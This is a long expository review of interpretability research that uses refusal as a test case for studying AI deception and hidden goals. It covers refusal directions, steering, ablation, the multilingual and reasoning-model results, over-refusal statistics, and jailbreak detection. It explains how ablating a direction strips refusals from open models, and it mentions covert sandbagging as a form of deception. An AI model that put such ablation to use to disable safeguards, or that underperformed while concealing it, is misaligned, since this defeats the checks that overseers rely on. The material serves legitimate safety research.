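# Refusal as a test case for safety interpretability, and what it cannot show

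## What refusal is and why researchers use it as a test case

Refusal is when a language model declines to do what a user asks, most often because the request looks harmful. For example, a user asks a chat assistant how to make a bomb, and it answers that it cannot help. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's reply using the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the reply. They now often study refusal, hoping it will serve as practice for studying strategic deception and hidden goals, which worry safety researchers more and are harder to study. Strategic deception is a system's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it.

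### How chat models come to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. To make a chat model, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers. Some of those requests are harmful, and developers pair these with refusals.

A model can learn to refuse from surprisingly little safety data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a mixture of 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, then complied with only 2% of the requests in each of two standard collections of harmful prompts. It also refused many harmless requests, an error researchers call false refusal. On two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it complied about 40%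 of the time. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it could not provide information that might cause harm.

In the same experiment, Kim and Kim split the typical refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. When they deleted the statements from the training data and kept the rationales, compliance on the two sets of innocent requests rose to 71% and 60%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one collection and rose to 6% on the other. Much of the over-refusal, then, came from the stock statement, which the model had learned to attach to alarming words as well as to harmful intent. Part of what researchers find when they study refusal inside a model may therefore be a reaction to vocabulary.

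Refusals also come in degrees. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges these into two classes for analysis. Developers have been moving towards the middle of that scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, but changed the training for GPT-5 to reward the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy. In an example from OpenAI's accompanying announcement of the same title, a user asks for the exact current and wiring needed to set off fireworks. The older model o3 did the calculation, while GPT-5 declined to give the numbers, pointed to the relevant standards, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.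 OpenAI's published specification of model behaviour (2025) now lists "refusal or safe completion" as the exceptions to following instructions. The yes-or-no behaviour that made refusal attractive to researchers in 2024 was partly a result of how developers trained models at the time.

### Activations, directions and interventions

The model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, which passes through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

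An activation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and a single number measures how far an activation lies along it. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that an activation has a large value along one direction when the text is in French and along another when a request is dangerous.

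The simplest way to look for such a direction is difference in means, which subtracts one average activation from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, before the model begins its answer. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one at every layer and each of those token positions, which gave them a set of candidate directions. They then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose the candidate that worked best, and concluded that this single direction mediates refusal.

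Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. The average activation is (5,6) for harmful prompts and (2,2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3,4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6,0.8). An activation's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. A new prompt with activation (4,5) scores 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4, which is above the midpoint, so it is classified as harmful.

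That scoring rule is a probe: a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property off the activations. While a probe only observes activations, steering changes them along a direction as the model runs, to see how behaviour changes. Adding (3,4) to the harmless average (2,2) gives (5,6), the average for harmful prompts. When Arditi and colleagues did the equivalent in a real model, Gemma 7B, and prompted it for the health benefits of yoga, it generated a refusal stating that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

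Ablation cancels part of a model's activation or computation to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Ablating a direction means multiplying its unit vector by the activation's score and subtracting the result from the activation. For (4,5), we subtract 6.4 × (0.6,0.8) = (3.84,5.12), which leaves (0.16,−0.12), with a score of zero. The same operation moves both averages to (0.32,−0.24), so the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one no longer reaches the later layers.

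A probe may pick up information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, because probes detect correlations and the cause may lie elsewhere. Steering and ablation do show that changing the direction changes the behaviour, but they don't show what the direction means. In the example above, the prompts were labelled harmful or harmless, and the calculation did not include whether the model refused. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that came before the paper, uses "refusal direction" as a convenient name and allows that the vector might represent "harm", "danger", or something no person could put into words.

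### Model systems and the extrapolator's circle

In *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) describe model organisms, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, as species that researchers study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially humans. More generally, a model system is a convenient case that researchers study in depth to learn about other cases. Ankeny and Leonelli ask about the scope of any such system, which is the range of other organisms it can stand in for, and its target, which is the range of phenomena it can be used to study.

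For language models, scope would mean the other models a finding applies to, and target would mean the other behaviours it applies to. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, which is decent evidence of scope but not evidence about whether deception works like refusal.

Researchers can reasonably choose a system because it is convenient to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) cites the physiologist August Krogh, who held in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal on which one can study them most conveniently. Physiologists chose the squid for nerve research because its giant axon is large enough for their electrodes. The entry also reports that some philosophers think organisms chosen for one accessible feature usually do not support broad generalisations. Refusal seems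 more like the squid than the fruit fly, whose biology researchers have studied broadly for decades. This does not necessarily rule out wider lessons, since the squid's axon taught physiologists a great deal about nerves in general.

In biology, shared ancestry often justifies generalizing from one case to another, as Levy and Currie point out. Refusal and deception in the same model share weights and a residual stream, but they have different histories. Developers teach refusal with labelled examples, while nobody sets out to teach strategic deception outside of experiments. It is hard to say how far the shared weights and residual stream justify generalizing from refusal to deception.

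The philosopher Daniel Steel called the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To know that a model system is a good guide to a target, researchers must already know something about the target. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) illustrates this with a case where X causes Y in population A by way of Z, and the question is whether X also causes Y in population B. It would help to check that X leads to Z and Z leads to Y in B, but that check would already answer the question without any need to study A.

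Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, retells its main example. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but studies did not find that they do so in mice. Researchers cannot ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break the poison down. They found that the second phase of metabolism detoxifies it very effectively in mice but not in rats or humans. Researchers could therefore establish that the rat was the better guide with only partial knowledge of humans.

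Khosrowi doubts that this works everywhere. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and had developed the cancers, and the question was whether the poison had caused them. Khosrowi argues that when neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target, the statistical data that economists prefer cannot show whether the two systems are alike enough. Some questions in safety research are of this second kind, such as how a future model would conceal a goal that no present model has. The outlook is better for deception in existing models, where a handful of trusted cases would allow a stage-by-stage comparison with refusal, but someone has to produce those cases first.

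### What makes refusal convenient

Researchers may choose refusal as a test case because it is easier to study than the safety properties they most want to understand. If so, their findings about refusal may not tell them much about those properties.

Researchers disagree about whether refusal research deserves the comparison, but refusal is easier to study than strategic deception or hidden goals, partly because a single prompt can trigger it. The standard tests need no long conversation or tools. Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful instructions, each given on its own, and capped each reply at 512 tokens. Strategic deception is harder to produce. An experimenter can tell a model to lie in one line, but a lie told on instruction does not mislead the person who gave the instruction. A real case needs a situation in which someone's false belief would bring about something the model is aiming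 for, and such situations take work to build. A single prompt would reveal a hidden goal only by luck, because the goal may appear only in circumstances the investigator has never thought of.

Refusal is also easy to see in a model's output. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". They acknowledged that this method is crude and added a second model to judge whether the text was harmful. Replies like GPT-5's on fireworks make phrase-counting even cruder, but a person reading a refusal can generally recognize it. By contrast, a successful deception reads like an honest answer, and a model with a hidden goal can be as helpful as any other model for as long as that serves the goal.

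Refusal and deception can overlap. Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the document in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Under that document, Claude may decline a task without giving reasons, but it should do so as a "transparent conscientious objector" and should not hand over deliberately poor work while implying that this is its best. A model that hides its unwillingness to help is being deceptive, and checking its output against a list of refusal phrases will not detect this.

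Contrasting prompts are also plentiful. Several collections of harmful requests are public, ordinary requests are available in any quantity, and cases in between are not hard to write. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* uses 300 requests on ten topics, graded from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Researchers studying deception or hidden goals don't have prompts that come already labelled in this way. Deception is far harder to label because it depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about, and researchers would need to know a hidden goal before they could write contrasting prompts for it.

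Finally, open models refuse without any special training by the researcher. The 13 models in the 2024 study, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, were all popular chat models whose weights anyone could download. Ordinary chat models also mislead sometimes, but seldom on demand and seldom in a way that everyone would call strategic deception. To study hidden goals, researchers mostly have to train the goal into a model themselves. AI safety has borrowed the term "model organism" for such a model, one deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that others can test their methods on it.

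Biologists have faced this problem too. Ankeny and Leonelli describe alcoholism researchers who wanted to use mice and rats, which are reluctant to drink alcohol when they can have water. The researchers had to induce the addiction, so they set criteria for when an induced case counts. The animal must self-administer enough alcohol by mouth, for its effects rather than its taste; it must be willing to work for it; and it must develop tolerance and withdrawal. Planted goals in language models raise the same worry, but the criteria for them are less settled.

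### Method transfer and finding transfer

Researchers might learn about deception or hidden goals from refusal in two different ways. The first is method transfer, in which a technique developed on refusal also works on another property. For example, difference in means would transfer if applying it to honest and deceptive answers gave a direction that reliably detected deception. The second is finding transfer, in which a fact learned about refusal, such as that a single direction controls it, is also true of the other property.

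A direction might detect deception fairly well even though ablating it leaves the deception intact, because the model has other routes to the same behaviour. Even successful steering would not by itself identify the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, makes the corresponding point against Steel that we can infer that a cause operates in the target without knowing how it operates, since several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of effects.

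Ankeny and Leonelli argue that biologists cannot adopt gene-mapping techniques from a model organism without committing to some claim about what that organism represents. This seems too strong as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how doctors once used frogs as pregnancy tests, which worked because frogs responded to human hormones, whether or not frog reproduction resembled human reproduction.

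They do have a point about difference in means, however, because the method assumes that the property shifts activations in a consistent direction. In the two-dimensional model, if half of all deceptive answers shift the activation by (3,4) relative to honest ones and the other half shift it by (−3,−4), the average shift is (0,0). The method then finds nothing, even though every deceptive answer shifts the activation by a large amount. So this method can transfer only if part of the finding transfers too.

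The blog post that announced the single-direction result proposed future work to check whether other behaviours that developers train into a model have the same simple structure. It gave the example of backdoor triggers, which are secret inputs that switch on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show.

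## Intervention experiments on refusal itself

In 2023 Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso set out to find the refusal circuit (the set of model parts and connections that together produce refusal) of one chat model, Llama 2 7B. They found only its rough outlines and fell back on a simpler idea. That work produced the single-direction result and became the founding study of this line of research.

### The search for a circuit

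Their first blog post, *Refusal mechanisms*, describes experiments with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions on one template, such as "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie". They saved the activations from a run on a harmful instruction and copied them, a piece at a time, into a run on a harmless one. If a copied piece makes the model refuse the harmless instruction, that piece is enough to cause refusal. For each attempt, they measured how much more likely the model was to start its answer with "Sorry" than with "Sure".

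Much of the effect came from six attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. When the output of these six alone was copied, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against ingredients "such as drugs or underage labor". Doubling their contribution led to outright refusals, including a refusal to explain how to make "a teddy bear or any other living being".

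In reply to a reader's question, the researchers said they had also tried the reverse experiment. When they silenced the six heads on a harmful request, or replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless request, the model still refused. The heads were therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary, evidently because other routes through the model could trigger it too.

The researchers had more success when they averaged what the six heads wrote into the residual stream and used the average as a steering direction, which could both cause and suppress refusals. They kept looking for the circuit with several more patching methods, but *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that they "struggled to use this to gain significant insight into refusal". A footnote in the post suggests this may be because fine-tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat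 model, seems to nudge activations towards certain regions more than it builds new circuits. If a model learns to refuse only during fine-tuning, there may be no separate refusal circuit to find. This is a guess made in hindsight, and the post does not test it.

### Two predictions

The new hypothesis was that many different harmful prompts produce the same intermediate feature, which makes the model write in a "should refuse" mode. If so, removing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on all 13 of their chat models, using the direction they had found for each model by difference in means.

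To insert the feature in the blog post's version, they measured how far harmful prompts lie along the direction on average, then moved each harmless prompt's activation along the direction to that average. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the direction is (0.6,0.8) and the average harmful prompt scores 7.8. Suppose a harmless prompt has the activation (4,1), which scores 3.2. That is 4.6 too low, so we add 4.6 × (0.6,0.8) = (2.76,3.68) and get (6.76,4.68), which scores 7.8. The activation still scores 2.6 along the line at right angles to the direction, so any other information about the prompt is preserved.

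They made this change at every token, but only at the layer where they had found the direction. The later layers then ran as usual on the altered activations. Many later papers use a simpler version that adds the same fixed amount of the direction to every activation.

They tried this on 128 harmless instructions. Asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that machine learning "can be used for malicious purposes". Asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification "can be addictive". These examples were picked for fun, but in both the model gave a reason for refusing that fitted the topic, so the added direction did more than put the word "sorry" at the front of an ordinary answer.

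The post calls this result unsurprising. Zou and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding a harmfulness direction to another model, Vicuna 13B, raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. But the new result is more persuasive than it might look, because the researchers chose their direction for the blog post only by how well it suppressed refusal. They hadn't checked whether it could also cause refusal, so that test could easily have failed.

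The other prediction held too: with the direction ablated, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

### What necessity and sufficiency license

Adding the direction shows that it is sufficient for refusal, at least at that strength and in those models. This is only weak evidence that the models normally refuse this way. The six attention heads had already passed a similar test and turned out to be one route among several.

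Ablation shows that the direction is necessary for refusal, in the sense that the models seldom refused the tested prompts without it. But removing the direction might stop refusals only because it disrupts the model more broadly. An ablation therefore needs a check that the model still works normally in other respects, and Arditi and colleagues found little change in general capabilities.

Passing both tests is good evidence that harmful requests cause refusal through this direction, or something close to it. It doesn't show that this is the only such direction, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

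The researchers could control refusal by intervening on the direction, but in the blog post they declined to say what it represents. They wrote that they did not fully understand how a model computes the direction from harmful text, or how the direction then leads to a written refusal. They allowed that a better method might find a cleaner direction, and they weren't certain that the result would hold for later models, which might be larger or trained differently.

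The post overstates one result. The researchers plotted the activations of harmful and harmless prompts and found that the two groups separate along the line on which the points vary most. They took this as "strong evidence" that refusal is one-dimensional. But they grouped the prompts by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused, so the plot supports a claim about harm. The evidence for a refusal direction comes from the interventions.

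### Other languages

The 2024 experiments were in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated the same prompts into 13 other languages and found that a direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusal in the other languages where the model normally refuses. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in these languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance to 0% in most of them.

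Yoruba was the exception. Three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba even without any intervention. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma reduced its compliance rate from 58% to 28%.

Models refuse less in some languages, even though the refusal direction is nearly the same across languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English, which weakens the signal along the shared direction. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score is 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Weak separation can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German, even though Yoruba has the higher score.

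Yoruba was also the only language in the set with really scarce data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

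Ivanova also took directions from the new languages and ablated them in other languages. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, raising compliance in English from 5% to 93%. The Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. In Bashkir, ablating the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model seldom refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language. This seems a little too strong. The Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, increases too large to be explained by the sampling margin of about four points either way. Ivanova's description of the overall pattern as "graded" fits these results better. The choice of layer may also be part of the problem. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction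 is almost at right angles to the English one, but the two align more closely several layers later.

The method will probably work poorly here, because if the model answers nine out of ten harmful prompts, the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts reflects very little refusal. The same problem would arise with any behaviour that a model seldom shows on the prompts used, and strategic deception is likely to be one.

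*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a related pattern across 18 languages and three models. In many lower-resource languages, a probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the activations did not reach far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

### Small models and reasoning models

The result has not held for every ordinary chat model either. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, an independent replication on a personal website, got the expected result with Qwen 1.8B, but found that removing any single direction in Llama 3.2 1B only weakened refusal.

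Reasoning models are a bigger change because they write a chain of thought before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and complying by the time it produces its first word, but a reasoning model could choose before the chain of thought, during it, or at the end.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. The researchers generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they came from the same chain, so for at least some prompts the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

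They then looked at the 32 prompts per model for which the chain mattered most. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, the first sentence of the chain often settled the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the chain settled the outcome more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that safety findings from imitation-trained models may not apply to models trained in other ways. This is a problem of scope, in Ankeny and Leonelli's sense, and it affects a good deal of academic work because researchers often use these models, which are small and free to download.

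Ablating a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. This loss makes ablation weaker evidence about refusal, because the direction also seems to contribute to other abilities.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. Using 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused, they steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to its chain of thought.

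| Chain of thought | Steering | Requests the model then complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| No chain | Yes | 70% |
| New chain, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| The steered chain, reused | No | 48% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that this model holds refusal jointly in its activations and in its chain of thought. The last row is good evidence for that, since the text alone accounted for about half the effect. But their title may suggest more than the results support, because the 39% comes from an artificial situation in which the model must answer straight after reading its own argument for refusing. When the steering could also act on the reasoning, one direction reversed 94% of refusals, which Yang and colleagues describe as matching ordinary chat models.

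*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the activation at the first token of the chain already encodes a choice to refuse or comply, that this choice closely matches the final reply, and that passages which read like deliberation have little influence on the outcome. These findings may conflict less with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues than they appear to. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found prompts that a model refused every time, and they chose the 32 prompts per model because the outcome varied. Perhaps reasoning models decide how to answer most requests immediately, and only a minority of outcomes depend on the reasoning they write.

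None of these experiments tested a leading commercial model. Yang and colleagues point out that the unaltered reasoning of such models is not available, so outside researchers could not repeat this experiment on them.

### What other researchers took from the study

The recipe is now routine. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracts a refusal direction from two 8-billion-parameter models and runs the addition and removal tests as a sanity check before using the direction to measure how closely the activations for different questions line up with refusal. Researchers have also applied the recipe to other traits, such as sycophancy.

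Much of the method's appeal is its simplicity. It needs no further training of the model, so it gives a baseline that more elaborate methods should beat. Its predictions can also be wrong, as they were in Llama 3.2 1B and in Bashkir. A researcher who only trains a probe and reports that it separates two sets of prompts runs much less risk of a failed prediction.

Testing a direction on fresh prompts matters because, with dozens of layers and several token positions to choose from, some candidate direction will probably look good by luck. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) derives its direction from 64 scenes, fixes it before the main analysis, and excludes those scenes from the 13 cases it studies.

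Checking for side effects has also become part of the method. Wang and colleagues discarded any candidate that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much. Without such a check, Yamaguchi and colleagues would have seen that their intervention increased compliance but missed that it damaged reasoning.

Some later papers also label the prompts differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* and *Question, Then Affirm* both compare prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. The resulting direction is more likely to represent refusal, but refused prompts will usually be more harmful too, so the new labels don't fully separate refusal from harmfulness.

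Refusal has become harder to measure. Yang and colleagues hand-labelled 50 replies from their reasoning model and found that a list of stock phrases, the kind of measure used in 2024, detected only 36% of the refusals, while a separate safety model detected 84%.

### Nanda's retrospective

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, wrote in a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that it is probably one of the most influential papers he has supervised. By then it had more than 400 citations, and he said it had inspired at least some research within all of the frontier labs. He added that, for a time, it was a common answer when he asked people what had drawn them into the field.

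The refusal direction was a "fallback idea" that Arditi had come up with from partial results, and Nanda already took it as standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction. "So I didn't think the paper was that big a deal," he writes. "I was wrong!" He often meets people who wrongly believe that steering originated with the paper. The researchers added the blog post's section on earlier work the day after publication, after a discussion in the comments led them to spell out which parts were new.

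Nanda attributes the paper's influence to its compelling application. Changing whether a model refuses is easy to do with interpretability techniques, hard to fake, and obvious to anyone who reads the output. Many readers had also never met the idea that concepts can be directions, so the paper got some credit for a much broader finding. Nanda had assumed that people outside research who wanted a model without refusals would retrain one, and he underestimated how much a cheaper and easier method would attract them.

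Nanda's account is relevant to whether the finding transfers to other behaviours. If interpretability researchers already expected most concepts to be single directions, then refusal was one more case that confirmed this general belief, and an unusually vivid one. Anyone who expects deception to have a single direction too is relying mainly on that belief. The refusal result supports it somewhat, but probably less than the paper's fame suggests, because Arditi and colleagues tested a behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into all 13 models.

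## Studies that break refusal into directions, features and circuits

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off using a single direction in all 13 of their models, which made it look about as simple as a language model's behaviour can be. Later researchers found a more complicated structure. Models represent harm separately from refusal and use different directions for different kinds of refusal, and in one Claude model a refusal feature leads to wrong answers. These findings matter for the comparison with deception because the hope that deception has a simple structure rests partly on refusal having one.

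### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model might have a single signal that means both "this is harmful" and "refuse", or it might have two signals that usually occur together. The 2024 experiments gave little evidence about which is true, because the models refused nearly every harmful prompt and answered nearly every harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

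They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds fixed markers after each instruction. When they deleted those markers, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

At the end of the instruction, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept lay close to the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same request lay close to the harmless ones it accepted.

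Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model had misjudged these requests by the end of the prompt. They took a direction from each place and steered with it. Both directions made models refuse harmless instructions, so this test could not distinguish them. They then added a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

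The harmfulness result is more convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusing words would not produce "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer here and a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could have kept the answer at "No" whatever the model represented about harm. When a reader asked what would happen without the two fixed answers, one of the researchers replied that a steered model may ignore the question and decline.

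Arditi and colleagues derived their 2024 direction from the tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues find the refusal signal. So the name "refusal direction" may fit better than the original method gave reason to expect, since Arditi and colleagues had sorted their prompts by harmfulness.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model. It was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models so that the two signals move together. A similar hope for detecting deception is that a model's activations will still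 represent the truth when its answer is false.

To study false refusals, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction across tasks, while false refusals had a different direction for each task. The average false-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Ablating the shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced false refusals by less, so it is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. Some of the difference between the two kinds of refusal may come from the prompts. A probe could distinguish the two kinds as early as the first layer, and Maskey and colleagues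 attribute this partly to differences in wording, because the prompts came from different datasets.

### Eleven directions and one control

Chat models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven sets of prompts that a model should not simply answer. Some involve hate speech or crime, some are incomplete, some need abilities the model lacks, and some treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means, using 32 prompts on each side, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

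In Gemma 2 9B, the eleven directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh prompts of the same kind had similarities above 0.95.

Yet steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. At the main strength tested, each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the prompts it should answer. With weaker steering, the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was also the same across directions. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests said it could not understand the question, while one steered along the direction for crime said that stealing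 is wrong.

Successful steering therefore doesn't show whether the model has one refusal mechanism or several. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pushing an activation 10 units along the first also moves it 5 units along the second. If 4 units along the second are enough to trigger a refusal, the first direction will appear to control refusal even if the model never uses it for that. A researcher who had tested any one of the eleven directions would have found that steering along it controls refusal, and could have concluded that refusal has a single direction.

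The overlap between the directions is also hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues compared most of their sets with the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the harmless average and the averages of two refusal sets form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore score about 0.5 just because both directions start from the same point. If so, the kinds of refusal may be even more distinct than their similarity scores make them appear.

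Ablation distinguished the directions better. On a common pool of harmful prompts that Gemma had refused, ablating any single direction reversed 0% to 14% of the refusals, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets reversed 81%. The mixed direction also reversed the most refusals in the other two models, although one single direction reversed 74% in Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction made refusals of safety prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% that their general safety direction reversed in Gemma's pooled test.

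They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite each activation as a few features from a large dictionary, to explain why steering along the eleven directions has a common effect. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles. When they rebuilt each direction from its refusal features, it closely matched the original, with similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97. On this account, the eleven directions are different mixtures of overlapping sets of features.

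Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used better-matched prompts to study three reasons for withholding an answer: the request is harmful, the model doesn't know the answer, or the question is ambiguous. The two prompts in each pair shared a template and differed only in the part that determined whether the model should answer. For ignorance, one prompt might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote a novel that does not exist. In Qwen3-4B, directions from 64 such pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from separately collected datasets. This result counts against the original method, which took its harmful and harmless prompts from different sources.

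The three directions had little in common. At the layers where each worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between harm and ignorance, 0.16 between ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 between harm and ambiguity. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the three probably do overlap somewhat, though directions taken from the same model are not random.

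Even with this small overlap, the harm and ignorance directions each affected the other two kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected ignorance abstentions but not harm abstentions. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked a model who played a nonexistent character. It first said it did not recall such a character, but after they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who does not exist either. Weakening a model's refusals this way may also make it more likely to invent facts. The evidence comes from two small models, tested only on prompts built in the same way as those that produced the directions.

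### Cones of directions

Difference in means gives one direction per comparison, so it can't show how many others would work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others with gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use to train models. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalised any direction whose ablation changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

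The resulting directions had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B normally scores 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 52.8, and ablating the new direction lowered it to 56.7.

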